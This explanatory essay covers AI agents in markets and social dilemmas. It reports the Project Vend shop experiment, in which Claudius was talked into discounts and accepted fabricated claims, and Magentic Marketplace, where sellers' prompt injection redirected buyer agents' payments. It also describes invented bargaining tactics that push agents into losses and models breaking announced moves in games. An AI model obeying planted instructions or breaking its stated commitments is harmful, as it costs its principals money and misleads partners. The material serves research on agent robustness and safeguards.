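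Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase of an experiment run with the AI evaluation company Andon Labs. For about a month, Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, chose a shop's stock, set the prices and dealt over Slack with customers, who were Anthropic employees. It was instructed to make a profit but lost money.

Employees talked Claudius into issuing discount codes, and others then used the codes to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave some items away, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. After one employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others requested them too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. The shop's steepest loss came from buying a large batch of cubes to sell for less than it had paid.

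The shop's safe policy, refusing any sale below cost, would have lost nothing, so the full loss on each cube counts as exploitability. Claudius did refuse orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances. But it didn't treat requests for bargains as something to refuse, and it didn't reliably learn from its losses. One employee questioned offering Anthropic staff a 25% discount when they made up 99% of customers. Claudius agreed and announced a plan to drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic suspects that training as a helpful assistant made the model too willing to grant requests.

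In December, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reported on a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. Anthropic also made several other changes:

- Claudius got a system for keeping customer records and could always see what it had paid for its stock.
- It could send payment links, so customers could pay before it ordered anything.
- Its instructions told it to research the price and delivery time of a new product before quoting.
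- A second agent, named Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive and set sales targets.

Weekly losses largely disappeared. After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. These figures overstate the improvement, because Cash also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which give up the whole price instead of part of it. When Claudius asked to treat a customer leniently, Cash approved about eight requests for every one it denied. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. Anthropic thinks the shop may have started making money despite Cash, and gives more credit to the research procedure. The effects are hard to separate, though, because employees were also getting tired of asking for deals.

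Some of them stopped asking and started making things up. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, one employee claimed, without evidence, that their whole part of the organization had voted for a particular one. Claudius accepted the claim and, after a further suggestion, announced that an employee had been elected the actual chief executive. Anthropic also lent the system to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*. As Huang, Payne and colleagues (2026) recount in *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, the reporters used invented business reasons and fabricated documents to get free snacks and deals that lost the shop money.

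### Agents buying from agents

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents acted as both buyers and sellers, trading the belongings of 69 employees. In the run whose deals were honored, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In parallel runs, some employees were represented by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. Yet employees rated the two models' deals as about equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale, so people whose agents do badly may not notice. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on its sales or prices.

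*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested sellers that, unlike those agents, had a reason to cheat. In this simulated market, built at Microsoft, agents shopped for up to 100 customers among 300 businesses, and an order had value only if it met all of the customer's requirements. Dishonest sellers used fake credentials, invented reviews, alarming claims about competitors, or prompt injection, which plants instructions to the buyer's agent in text that it reads.

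According to InfoQ (2025), prompt injection redirected every payment to the dishonest seller when the buyer's agent was GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20b or Qwen3-4b. GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b also paid dishonest sellers more when those sellers used fake credentials or reviews. Gemini 2.5 Flash was vulnerable only to the strongest injections. Huang and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to prompt injection.

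Buyers in this market could always go elsewhere, but they used this option poorly. Every language model strongly favoured the first proposal it received, which made a quick reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a seller as a better offer. Most contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. When agents saw 100 search results instead of 3, the customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. In the models described earlier, cooperators were protected because they could leave, but that freedom does little for an agent that accepts the first offer.

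Newer models are harder to cheat, but it can still be done. Huang and colleagues had one agent sell coffee beans to another. The seller had ten beans, each worth $4 to it, and the buyer had $30 and valued each bean at $8, so any price between $4 and $8 benefited both. When OpenAI's GPT-5.1 played both sides 1,000 times, every outcome was in this range. The researchers then generated about 30,000 odd bargaining tactics from Wikipedia articles and gave them to buyers, who invented, for example, treaties and technical limits on what they could pay. Some sellers then accepted less than $4. A seller talked down to $3 would sell all ten beans for $30 and end up $10 worse off than if it had refused to deal.

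Huang and colleagues suspect that these tactics work because safety training rarely covers them, since few people would fall for them. If so, agents trained to recognise known tricks will remain vulnerable to others.

### Responding to a cheat

Controlled games show more clearly how a model responds after a partner cheats it. An early study by Fontana and colleagues, cited in *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found that earlier models forgave more and retaliated less than people do in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Another early study, by Akata and colleagues, found that GPT-4 defected for good after its partner defected once, according to *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). GPT-4 was more forgiving when it was warned about possible mistakes.

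Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, tested five small open models against the four computer strategies that Hilbe and colleagues had used with students, two extortionate and two generous. Each model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each strategy. They measured how much more often the model cooperated with generous partners than with extorters (the gap was 34 percentage points among the students) and how much its cooperation fell after a partner cheated it. An unconditional cooperator scores zero on both measures.

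Models with ordinary instruction training were often reluctant to retaliate, which Jung and colleagues call passive compliance. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, tended to take the immediate gain, which undermined cooperation. A short reminder to maximize the total over all rounds made several of them more reciprocal, so those models could evidently reciprocate but didn't without the reminder.

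Always cooperating is the best reply to an extorter that never adapts, so a compliant model earns more against one than a model that resists. The drop in a model's cooperation after it is cheated is therefore a better sign of whether it retaliates than its earnings against extorters. These models are much smaller than those that companies are likely to trust with money.

### Promises that mean different things

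Language models can also announce their moves before acting. Shi and colleagues tested whether they follow through, using six games with five players and ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, publicly announced a move, and then acted after seeing all the announcements. The table shows how often agents deviated from their announced moves in two of the games when all five players were the same model.

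| Model | Game with few broken announcements | Game with many |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2** | 15.3% (Weakest Link) | 96.7% (Diner's Dilemma) |
| **Llama 4 Maverick** | 10.2% (Tragedy of the Commons) | 98.6% (El Farol Bar) |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 0% (Weakest Link) | 61.9% (Volunteer's Dilemma) |

In the games where models broke the most announcements, their private plans already described the deviation more than 90% of the time. These plans are also text the models generate, so they may not show how the models reached their decisions.

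An agent can break a promise by cooperating. In the Diner's Dilemma, players split a restaurant bill equally, so each gains by ordering an expensive meal, but they all do better if everyone orders a cheap one. GPT-5.2 and Llama agents both did the opposite of what they announced nearly every time. The GPT-5.2 agents announced cheap meals but ordered expensive ones, and got 2 points each. The Llama agents announced expensive meals but ordered cheap ones, and got almost the full 3 points. An agent that retaliated against every broken promise would have punished the Llama agents for cooperating.

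Some models became more honest with experience. Claude broke all its announcements in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma but only 6% in the next, and between 12% and 28% after that. GPT-5.2 became less honest in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where one player has to accept a loss or everyone loses. It broke 10% of its announcements at first and at least a third by the fifth round.

In mixed groups, some models treated announcements as commitments while others ignored them. This produced differences in payoff in the first round that lasted through all ten, even though the models saw every move and rated each other's trustworthiness after each round.

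### How much depends on the prompt

Prompt details that seem unimportant can also change how often a model cooperates. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, had two copies of a model play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with 30 runs for each version of the prompt. They wrote the same strategic persona in plain, descriptive or tabular form. They also varied the framing of the game (neutral, moral or in terms of risk) and the layout of the history of play. The table shows the largest difference in cooperation rate between any two versions, in percentage points.

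| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Format of the persona** | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| **Framing of the game** | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| **Format of the history** | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

Framing made no statistically significant difference for Gemini, and history made one only for GPT-5.2. The persona made a much larger difference. GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of rounds with the plain version of the persona and 23.0% with the descriptive version.

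The same change shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by only 27 points on average against four fixed strategies. The effect was probably larger between two copies because each reacts to the other's defections. It was also larger for Claude and Gemini, but smaller for DeepSeek.

A cooperation rate measured with one prompt is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave with a different prompt. This also applies to the results from *SODE* and *When Agents Lie*. Anyone deploying an agent needs to test it with the prompt it will use and against the models it is likely to interact with.

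### Kindness or a condition

Two common ways to make models more cooperative, according to Tewolde and colleagues, are to prompt them, for example with a prosocial persona, and to fine-tune them towards moral decisions. Neither protects a model from exploitation unless it also makes cooperation depend on what the partner does. Without that condition, a kinder model is closer to an unconditional cooperator. This is why, in the Trust-and-Split experiments described in the previous section, models trained to maximize both players' combined reward lost far more to a defector than models trained to reciprocate.

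A prompt can also include an instruction to reciprocate, and the reminder in *SODE* was more or less that. But such an instruction is easier to undo, because a change of format or a planted instruction may be enough. Tewolde and colleagues add that kindness depends on users and companies wanting kind agents, and that training for reasoning has tended to make models less cooperative. The six recent models they tested consistently defected in one-off dilemmas.

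They therefore tried changing the game instead of the model. Their benchmark combines four social dilemmas with four mechanisms: repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts. In its Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the partner gets 0.

A mediator is a third party that players can let choose their moves. Suppose it cooperates if both players use it and defects if only one does. A player who uses it gets 2 points if the partner does too, and never does worse than by defecting. A contract can instead require anyone who defects against a cooperator to give the partner 1.5 points. The defector then ends up with 1.5 points, less than the 2 from cooperating. The cooperator also ends up with 1.5, more than the 1 from mutual defection. Cooperating is therefore the better choice whatever the partner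 does.

Contracts and mediation produced the most cooperation. Repetition was much less effective when partners kept changing. Tewolde and colleagues also simulated populations in which the models that earned more became more common. Cooperation rose under the mechanisms, although this selection favours defection in the original games.

This is encouraging because the models mostly explained their cooperation as self-interest, so it didn't depend on their being kind. But someone has to run the mediator or enforce the contract, and correctly observe what each player did. Neither mechanism would have helped Claudius with a customer who lied about a vote.

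### Safeguards for deployed agents

The most promising safeguard is a limit on what the agent can lose, because it works even when the agent doesn't realize it is being cheated. In the coffee market, software that blocked every sale below $4 would have prevented all the sellers' losses, whatever the buyers told them. A written rule is weaker because the agent can break it, as Seymour Cash did when it announced that nothing would sell at a margin below 50% and still approved most requests for leniency. The limit also has to cover refunds and credits, or the agent will lose money through those instead, as happened in the shop. Anthropic has not reported a test of a limit that the agent could not override.

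Persistent records would let a shop recognise a customer who had lied before. Anthropic added customer records together with other changes, so the effect of the records alone is unknown. The models in *SODE* could see the whole history of a game, and many still failed to retaliate. A record therefore probably needs a rule, such as giving no more credit to a customer whose last claim was false. That combination is also untested, and it would fail against customers who can return under a new name.

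Verification has better support, since Anthropic counts the requirement to check prices and delivery times among its most effective changes. But those checks covered facts about products, while the later tricks relied on false claims about people and events. To catch those claims, an agent would have to consult a source the customer doesn't control, and neither report on the shop describes a test of this.

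Sellers in the coffee market could always refuse to deal, but some still accepted a loss. A more suspicious agent would refuse more often, but it would also turn away more honest customers. Claudius already missed good deals, including an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells for $15 online. Anthropic doesn't report how many honest customers Claudius refused, so we can't tell how much a stricter policy would lose.

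Human oversight prevented some of the worst outcomes. Claudius could not make purchases without checking with a human, and the project's overseers took back the chief executive's job after Claudius declared an employee elected to it. But both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead until an employee happened to tell them that such contracts are illegal in the United States. An agent that has been fooled may see no reason to ask for help, so a fixed criterion, such as the size or type of the deal, should determine when it refers a deal to a person. That person also needs comparable prices, since the people in Project Deal judged their agents' worse deals to be as fair as the better ones.

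## Whether conditional cooperation is a threat

"I will cooperate only if you do" has the same form as "I will hurt you unless you pay". Both discourage a choice by attaching an unwelcome consequence to it. Many people think it is wrong to make threats and unwise to give in to them, so an agent needs to know whether conditional cooperation is a threat.

### Threats, warnings and promises

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) defines a threat as saying you will do something that you would clearly prefer not to do when the time came. The person making the threat therefore has to convince the other person that he has bound himself to do it. If he would want to do it anyway, Schelling calls it a warning. For example, telling a trespasser that you will call the police is a warning, but telling him that you will shoot him is a threat.

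A promise is also a commitment, but the other party can enforce it or release the promiser from it. *Insights from 'The Strategy of Conflict'* points out that a successful threat is never carried out, while a successful promise has to be kept. Schelling concluded that threats and promises are best seen as two aspects of one tactic, since most conditional commitments contain some of each.

With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, TFT combines a warning with a promise. If Ben always defects, Ann gets 1 point by defecting and 0 by cooperating, so she would want to retaliate anyway. Her promise is to cooperate when Ben does, which goes against her immediate interest because she gets 3 points when she could take 5.

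Ann's retaliation can still become a threat, in the sense that her strategy requires it but she would prefer not to carry it out. If Ben also plays TFT and defects by mistake, retaliating starts an echo of alternating defections, so Ann would do better to let the mistake pass.

### Comparing the outcome with a baseline

The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a different approach in 1969. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* summarises it, Ann coerces Ben into not defecting if she credibly tells him she will make defecting less attractive than not defecting, and he refrains partly for that reason. But a shopkeeper who hands over goods only for money also makes not paying less attractive. Nozick separated threats from offers by comparing the outcome with a baseline of how the other person would normally have fared.

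A proposal is a threat if the outcome the recipient likes less is worse than what would normally happen, and an offer if that outcome is normal. A robber makes a threat because a victim who keeps her money gets hurt, which is worse than normal. A customer who doesn't pay for a holiday gets no holiday, which is normal, so the salesman has made an offer. A proposal that combines a reward for agreeing with harm for refusing is therefore a threat.

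The baseline in the table is mutual defection, worth 1 point, because that is what Ann and Ben get without a deal. As a further test, the last column shows whether Ann's response would be worth carrying out if it had no effect on Ben's behaviour.

| Ann's response | Ben's points per round | Below the baseline? | Worth it without any effect on Ben? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TFT defects against a persistent defector** | 1 | No | Yes (1 instead of 0) |
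| **TFT defects in the round when Ben returns to cooperation** | 0 | Yes | Yes (5 instead of 3) |
| **Ann defects and pays 1 point to fine a defector 4** | −3 | Yes | No (0 instead of 1) |
| **Ann extorts an unconditional cooperator (χ = 3)** | 1.91 on average | No | Yes (3.73 instead of 3) |

Against a persistent defector, TFT can only withdraw a benefit, because a player who defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma always gets at least 1 point. Pushing a defector below that baseline requires an extra move, such as a fine, which costly punishment provides. But a fine doesn't always go that far. In the public goods example, Dan still had 26 tokens after three players punished him, more than the 20 he would have had if nobody had contributed.

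TFT does push Ben below the baseline in the round when he returns to cooperation, but he gained 5 points by defecting the round before, so he still averages 2.5 over the two rounds. This defence fails after a false alarm, because Ben never gained the 5 points.

Whether the extorter is making a threat also depends on the period chosen. She leaves Ben with 0 in 4 of every 11 rounds, but his average is above 1, so over the whole relationship he does better than he would without her. By this test she is making him an unfair offer, not a threat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as exploitation when someone uses a stronger bargaining position to keep most of the gains, and many philosophers distinguish exploitation from coercion.

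### Which baseline to use

Nozick's baseline was the "normal or natural or expected course of events", which can mean either what usually happens or what ought to happen. Nozick illustrated the ambiguity with a slave owner who regularly beats a slave, then proposes to spare him one beating if he performs some task. The proposal is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with how anyone should treat the slave. Where the two baselines differ, Nozick used the one that the recipient would prefer.

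The same ambiguity affects Ann and Ben. If they have cooperated for years, Ben expects 3 points a round, and a fall to 1 leaves him worse off than expected. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought such a baseline too unstable. *Coercion* (2026), a teaching handout, gives the example of a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than before, but he is only making them a poorer offer.

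Alan Wertheimer instead asks whether the proposal would leave someone worse off than he ought to be, often by violating his rights. For Ben, the answer depends on whether Ann owes him cooperation. She might if she had promised it, but most agreements don't oblige one side to keep cooperating after the other has broken them.

David Zimmerman rejects moral baselines in *Coercive Wage Offers*. People object to coercion because it undermines freedom, he argues, so a definition of coercion shouldn't assume the wrong it is supposed to explain. His baseline is how the recipient would fare without the proposer's interference. Suppose an employer offers a destitute islander a tiny wage while preventing anyone from building a boat. The wage is better than nothing but worse than what the islander could earn by leaving. By this standard, an extorter who also kept Ben from finding other partners would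 be coercing him.

### The case for each view

The view that all deterrence is threatening rests on the purpose of deterrence. Retaliation deters Ben only because he dislikes it. Grant Lamond argues that the distinctive wrong in a coercive threat is proposing an action because the other person doesn't want it. A baseline doesn't change that purpose, and losing cooperation can hurt more than paying a fine. Joan McGregor therefore looks at power instead of baselines. On her account, a bargain can be coercive if one person depends on a stronger party who influences whether he suffers serious harm and who takes advantage of this.

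The opposing view is that people must be free not to deal with each other. If refusing to cooperate were a threat, every price tag would be a threat too, and only ALLC would be free of threats. If Ann cooperates while Ben defects, she gets 0 points, which is below her baseline of 1. If she defects too, they each get 1, which is no less than Ben would have had without her.

This second view is more convincing about TFT's response to a persistent defector, because Ann is hardly obliged to keep accepting a loss. It is weaker if Ben has no other partner and badly needs one, or if Ann's condition has nothing to do with their cooperation. Governments sometimes impose unrelated conditions of this kind, for example by making highway funding depend on laws that have nothing to do with highways.

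To help identify pure leverage, we can ask whether a sanction would be worthwhile even if it didn't change anyone's behaviour. A fine fails this test because Ann loses a point by imposing it and gets nothing back unless Ben changes. But passing the test doesn't show that a response is fair, since an unprovoked defection also passes, as does a fine imposed by someone who enjoys revenge.

### Refusing to give in

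The distinction becomes more important when agents can make credible commitments. Schelling observed that people and nations have no simple, universal way to do this. AI systems might have one. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* suggests that one system could verify another's goals by running a faithful simulation of it. Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020) sets out a research agenda for preventing conflict between very powerful AI systems, drawing on game theory, international relations and other fields.

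Credible commitments make promises easier to trust, but they also make threats more effective and can lock in incompatible demands. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives the example of two AIs that each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource. If each AI learns of the other's commitment too late, neither successor can back down.

One defence is a policy of never giving in to threats. Schelling thought that someone who seems too obstinate to heed a threat may deter others from making it, but only if they can see the obstinacy beforehand. If the threatener commits to the threat anyway, both sides lose. Baumann adds that threateners might punish an agent for adopting such a policy, to discourage others from doing the same.

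The policy also requires an agent to recognise a threat. If Ben's agent treats TFT's condition as a threat and refuses to cooperate, it gets 1 point a round instead of 3. Two conditional cooperators that both made this mistake would never cooperate.

Here the last column of the table is a better guide than the baseline. If Ben never responds to fines, Ann has no reason to give up points to fine him, so his refusal can prevent the threat. Withdrawing cooperation still gains her at least 1 point in that round whatever he does, so his refusal can't prevent that. Refusing an unfair offer can also make sense, because an extorter who adapts may settle for a fairer split. Baumann warns that even detecting threats is hard, because a machine has to distinguish them from trade that benefits both sides.

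### Surrogate goals

Refusing to give in to a threat is most dangerous when the other side carries it out. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that an agent adopts so that people will threaten that goal instead of something the agent's owner values. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post.

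*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that fits Ann and Ben. Ben runs his business through an AI agent, and Ann threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking him unless he leaves the local market. Ben has his agent treat Ann burning $100 as just as bad as her running the advertisements, so she can threaten to burn the money instead.

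| Outcome | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent gives in** | +$200 | −$300 |
| **The agent refuses and Ann runs the advertisements** | −$100 | −$500 |
| **The agent refuses and Ann burns the money** | −$100 | $0 |

If the agent refuses one threat in five and Ann always follows through, she gains $140 on average with either threat. Ben's average loss falls from $340 to $240 when she threatens to burn the money. He still loses the market four times out of five, so the surrogate goal reduces the damage from carried-out threats but doesn't stop extortion.

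This is a safe Pareto improvement, meaning a change that leaves everyone at least as well off, and someone better off, however they would otherwise have played. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the general idea in 2022. Ann and Ben don't have to agree on how often his agent would have refused, because the change leaves neither of them worse off at any rate of refusal. Ann also has no reason to punish Ben for adopting the change, as she might if he committed to never giving in.

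### Objections and replies

Ann has no reason to prefer the new threat either, so she might still choose the advertisements. Ben could make his agent slightly less willing to give in to the original threat, but Oesterheld and colleagues point out that this would change its behaviour for the worse if Ann ignored the surrogate goal.

The two threats also have to be equally attractive to Ann. If burning money is easier than running advertisements, Ben will face more threats, and if it is harder, Ann will keep threatening to run the advertisements. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) notes that the threatener may be the only one who knows how much each threat would harm them, for example by damaging their reputation. In an earlier post, Baumann recommends a surrogate that resembles the original goal closely enough for changing circumstances to affect both threats alike.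 This helps, but Ben still lacks Ann's information about the two threats.

Ann must also believe that the agent cares about the burned money. Ben himself loses nothing if she burns it, so he would now like his agent to refuse. Baumann suggests building surrogate goals into AI systems from the start. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study safe Pareto improvements based on commitments that others can check afterwards.

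Eliezer Yudkowsky, who independently proposed a similar idea, objected that such an agent would not be stable, because once it cares about burned money, it has the same reason to protect that goal with another surrogate or to delete it. Baumann replies that the agent could commit to keeping its goals. Alternatively, it could choose its whole policy in advance, including how to respond to surrogate threats, without changing what it values.

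Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can follow such a policy, using 101 scenarios that paired an ordinary threat with an equally costly surrogate one. Fine-tuning a model to respond alike to both threats worked much better than telling it to adopt the surrogate goal. So did using three separate prompts to detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the ordinary one, and respond to the translation. The prompt for the final decision therefore never revealed that the threat was harmless. This three-prompt method also had the fewest side effects. These results are encouraging about the agent being threatened, but they don't show whether threateners would switch to the surrogate.

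Another worry is that making conflict less harmful will encourage people to risk it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, avoid this by preserving the players' incentives. In their version of Chicken, two players choose whether to dare or swerve. They get −9 each if both dare and 3 each if both swerve. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. Binding commitments and payments between the players replace each payoff v with 0.5v + 2.5. If both dare, each player then gets −2 instead of −9, and no other outcome gets worse. The change halves every difference between a player's payoffs, so whichever choice was better before is still better, and neither player has a new reason to dare.

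Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that players will treat two games with the same structure in the same way. Language models may not, since the format of a prompt changed their cooperation so much in the experiments described earlier. Agents might also make commitments that rule out safe Pareto improvements. *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes early work on testing models for this.

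However, surrogate goals can't replace tit-for-tat's retaliation. If Ann responded to Ben's defections by burning money but went on cooperating, he would keep exploiting her. Unlike a symbolic sanction, withdrawing cooperation protects her even when it doesn't change his behaviour.

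## Accepting some exploitation to lower the risk of conflict

Withdrawing cooperation protects Ann only if the dispute doesn't escalate. In most of the games so far, players lose a few points in a round of retaliation and can then return to cooperation. Between states, or between AI systems that control weapons or large amounts of money, retaliation could start a conflict that does far more damage than the original cheating. In those settings, an agent that lets some cheating pass might do better overall, even when it is certain the cheating was deliberate. Generous tit for tat forgives less than this, because it keeps forgiveness low enough to make defection unprofitable.

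### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose Ann suspects a partner of cheating her. If she ignores the suspected defection, she loses 2 points (the numbers here are invented). If she retaliates, she avoids that loss but runs a 5% risk of a conflict that would lose her 100 points, so her expected loss is 5 points. Ann does better by ignoring the defection.

That changes if people learn that she is lenient. If the number of exploiters triples, she loses 6 points a year, whereas a reputation for retaliating would have kept her expected loss at 5. Ann could easily overlook this, because in each case she still loses 2 points by ignoring the exploitation and 5 by retaliating. She has to compare whole policies, including how many people would cheat under each one.

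In general, leniency is the better policy if

md < rL,

where d is the loss from ignoring one defection, m is how many times more often people cheat a lenient agent, r is the risk that retaliation starts a conflict, and L is the loss from that conflict. With Ann's numbers, leniency is better until m reaches 2.5. If the conflict would cost 1,000 points, it is better until m reaches 25. But if the conflict costs 100 and the risk is only 1%, retaliating is better even if leniency attracts nobody. The argument therefore depends on r and L, which are hard to estimate for a kind of conflict that has never happened.

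The value of m is uncertain too, because retaliation doesn't always deter. In *Does Aggression Deter or Invite Reciprocal Behavior?*, Benard, Berg and Mize describe the evidence as mixed. They suggest that whether aggression deters people or provokes them depends on how far people can increase their ability to harm each other.

### When both sides think they are being fair

Ann may also misjudge what counts as cheating. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, studied games with several reasonable ways to cooperate, where each player prefers a different one. Their simplest example is a version of Bach or Stravinsky, in which two people want to attend a concert together. Ann's points are listed first.

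| | Ben chooses Bach | Ben chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann chooses Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann chooses Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Bach gives the higher total, 5 points instead of 4. Stravinsky is better for whoever gets less, 2 points instead of 1. Both standards are impartial, meaning neither depends on which player is Ann and which is Ben. But if Ann insists on Bach and Ben on Stravinsky, they both get nothing. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement.

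They also designed a bargaining version of Coins. Two coins appear at a time: a Cooperation coin, which the players can collect only by stepping on it together, and a Disagreement coin, which only the player of the same colour can collect. The players get the highest total by always taking the Cooperation coin, but one of them benefits more from it. A standard that penalizes inequality therefore allows the other player to sometimes take the Disagreement coin.

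Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately and then paired them, as might happen if two companies each built a negotiating system. Some agents used LOLA, the opponent-shaping method described earlier, and others used a version of amTFT that can maximize any chosen welfare standard and that punishes by minimizing the partner's points. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the original Coins, where there is one obvious way to cooperate, the paired agents generally cooperated. In the two bargaining games, they did slightly worse if they shared a welfare standard and much worse if they didn't. LOLA agents had no explicit standard, but separate training runs of the concert game settled on different concerts, so agents from different runs often failed to meet.

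amTFT has only one way to play the concert game. It doesn't count a partner's different choice as a defection, because nobody gains by going to a concert alone. In the bargaining version of Coins, however, it counts some of the partner's moves as defections and punishes them, even though the partner is following an impartial standard.

Stastny and colleagues prove that in some repeated games, two agents can each follow a policy that is optimal by that agent's own standard and still end up punishing each other forever. Each then gets no more than it could guarantee itself against a partner trying to minimize its payoff.

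People have the same trouble. In *Normative conflicts and feuds*, Nikiforakis, Noussair and Wilkening (2012) ran a public goods experiment in which members benefited unequally from the project, so they could reasonably disagree about how much each should contribute. Punishment was much more likely to provoke counter-punishment than when everyone benefited equally. The possibility of a feud kept contributions up, but the feuds wiped out the gains. Koch, Nikiforakis and Noussair found that groups with such differences were less likely to reach an agreement if they could punish each other before they could talk. This favours holding back from punishment before the sides have discussed what they expect of each other.

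### Agents that accept more than one norm

Stastny and colleagues' remedy is a norm-adaptive policy, which can follow different norms in different circumstances. Their modified amTFT has a set of acceptable standards. If the partner seems to be following a different standard, the agent picks again at random from its set. It punishes only if a disagreement over norms can't explain the partner's behaviour.

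The table gives results for the bargaining version of Coins. A score of 1 is the best possible result by one of the two standards, and 0 is a complete failure to cooperate.

| Standards the first agent accepts | Partner accepts only the highest total | Partner accepts only the inequality penalty | Partner accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Only the highest total** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Only the inequality penalty** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
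| **Either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

One flexible agent was enough to raise the worst score from 0.12 to at least 0.69. But two inflexible agents with different standards scored 0.92 when they swapped roles, probably because the player entitled to extra coins under the inequality penalty then didn't believe in it and so never took them. If so, disagreement about fairness is dangerous mainly when one side claims more than the other thinks it deserves.

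A flexible agent can end up with the outcome it likes less. If Ann accepts either concert and Ben accepts only Stravinsky, they go to Stravinsky, and Ann gets 2 points instead of the 4 she would get from Bach. She still does better than if she insisted on Bach, so this is closer to extortion than to exploitability as defined earlier. Stastny and colleagues call her exploitable in the broader sense that Ben gains by being less flexible than she is.

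They show that no cleverer policy can avoid this. Suppose that going to Bach every time is an equilibrium. Then Ben can't get more than 1 point a round by insisting on Stravinsky, because otherwise he would insist. If Ann changes her policy so that an insistent Ben gets more than 1, he has a reason to insist, and going to Bach every time is no longer an equilibrium. Ann can make cooperation more robust only by giving up some of her protection against a stubborn partner, even if the two can communicate perfectly.

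She doesn't have to accept every demand, though. In another of their examples, one outcome gives the players 15 and 10 points and another gives them 1 and 11. No impartial standard favours the second outcome, so a flexible agent could still refuse it. This may be difficult to judge in practice. Stastny and colleagues' agents knew each other's payoffs and chose from a short list of standards written by their designers, but a real partner might misstate its payoffs or invent a principle that favours itself.

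### Which causes of conflict leniency addresses

Conflict can also arise without normative disagreement. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, argues that because war is costly and risky, rational states should nearly always be able to find a settlement that both prefer to war. He argues that essentially two things can stop them. They may have private information about their strength or resolve and a reason to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to commit to keeping the settlement.

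*When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) applies and extends this account to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better. The table lists the main causes of conflict the paper identifies, with an assessment of whether leniency would help.

| Cause | Example | Would leniency help? |
|---|---|---|
| **Private information** | A country attacks because it wrongly expects its rival to give in quickly. | Sometimes. Conceding can avoid a fight, but it can also make a country look weak. |
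| **Inability to commit** | A country attacks a rising rival before the rival becomes too strong. | Not much. The rival's patience today doesn't bind it later. |
| **Incompatible commitments** | Two agents each commit to punishing anything less than the split they want. | Yes. An agent that accepts more splits is less likely to clash. |
| **Preferences that favour conflict** | An agent values harming the other side, or would rather punish forever than compromise. | Not if the other side has them. |

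Powell (2006) classes disputes over something indivisible, such as a holy site, as commitment problems rather than as a separate category. This is because the two sides could draw lots, but the loser would then have no reason to accept the result.

Advanced AI systems might avoid some of these conflicts by letting others inspect copies of them, or by jointly building a successor bound to keep a treaty. Clifton and colleagues give several reasons why this may not be enough. AI systems might become able to start destructive conflicts before they can inspect one another, and a system that stops to make itself more transparent could fall behind its rivals. Some systems may also be too complex for anyone to verify. Even perfect credibility wouldn't prevent incompatible commitments, such as the two demands for 60% of a resource described earlier. One partial remedy is a commitment with a fallback,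 under which two sides whose demands clash try another round of bargaining before either punishes the other. Safe Pareto improvements are a related precaution.

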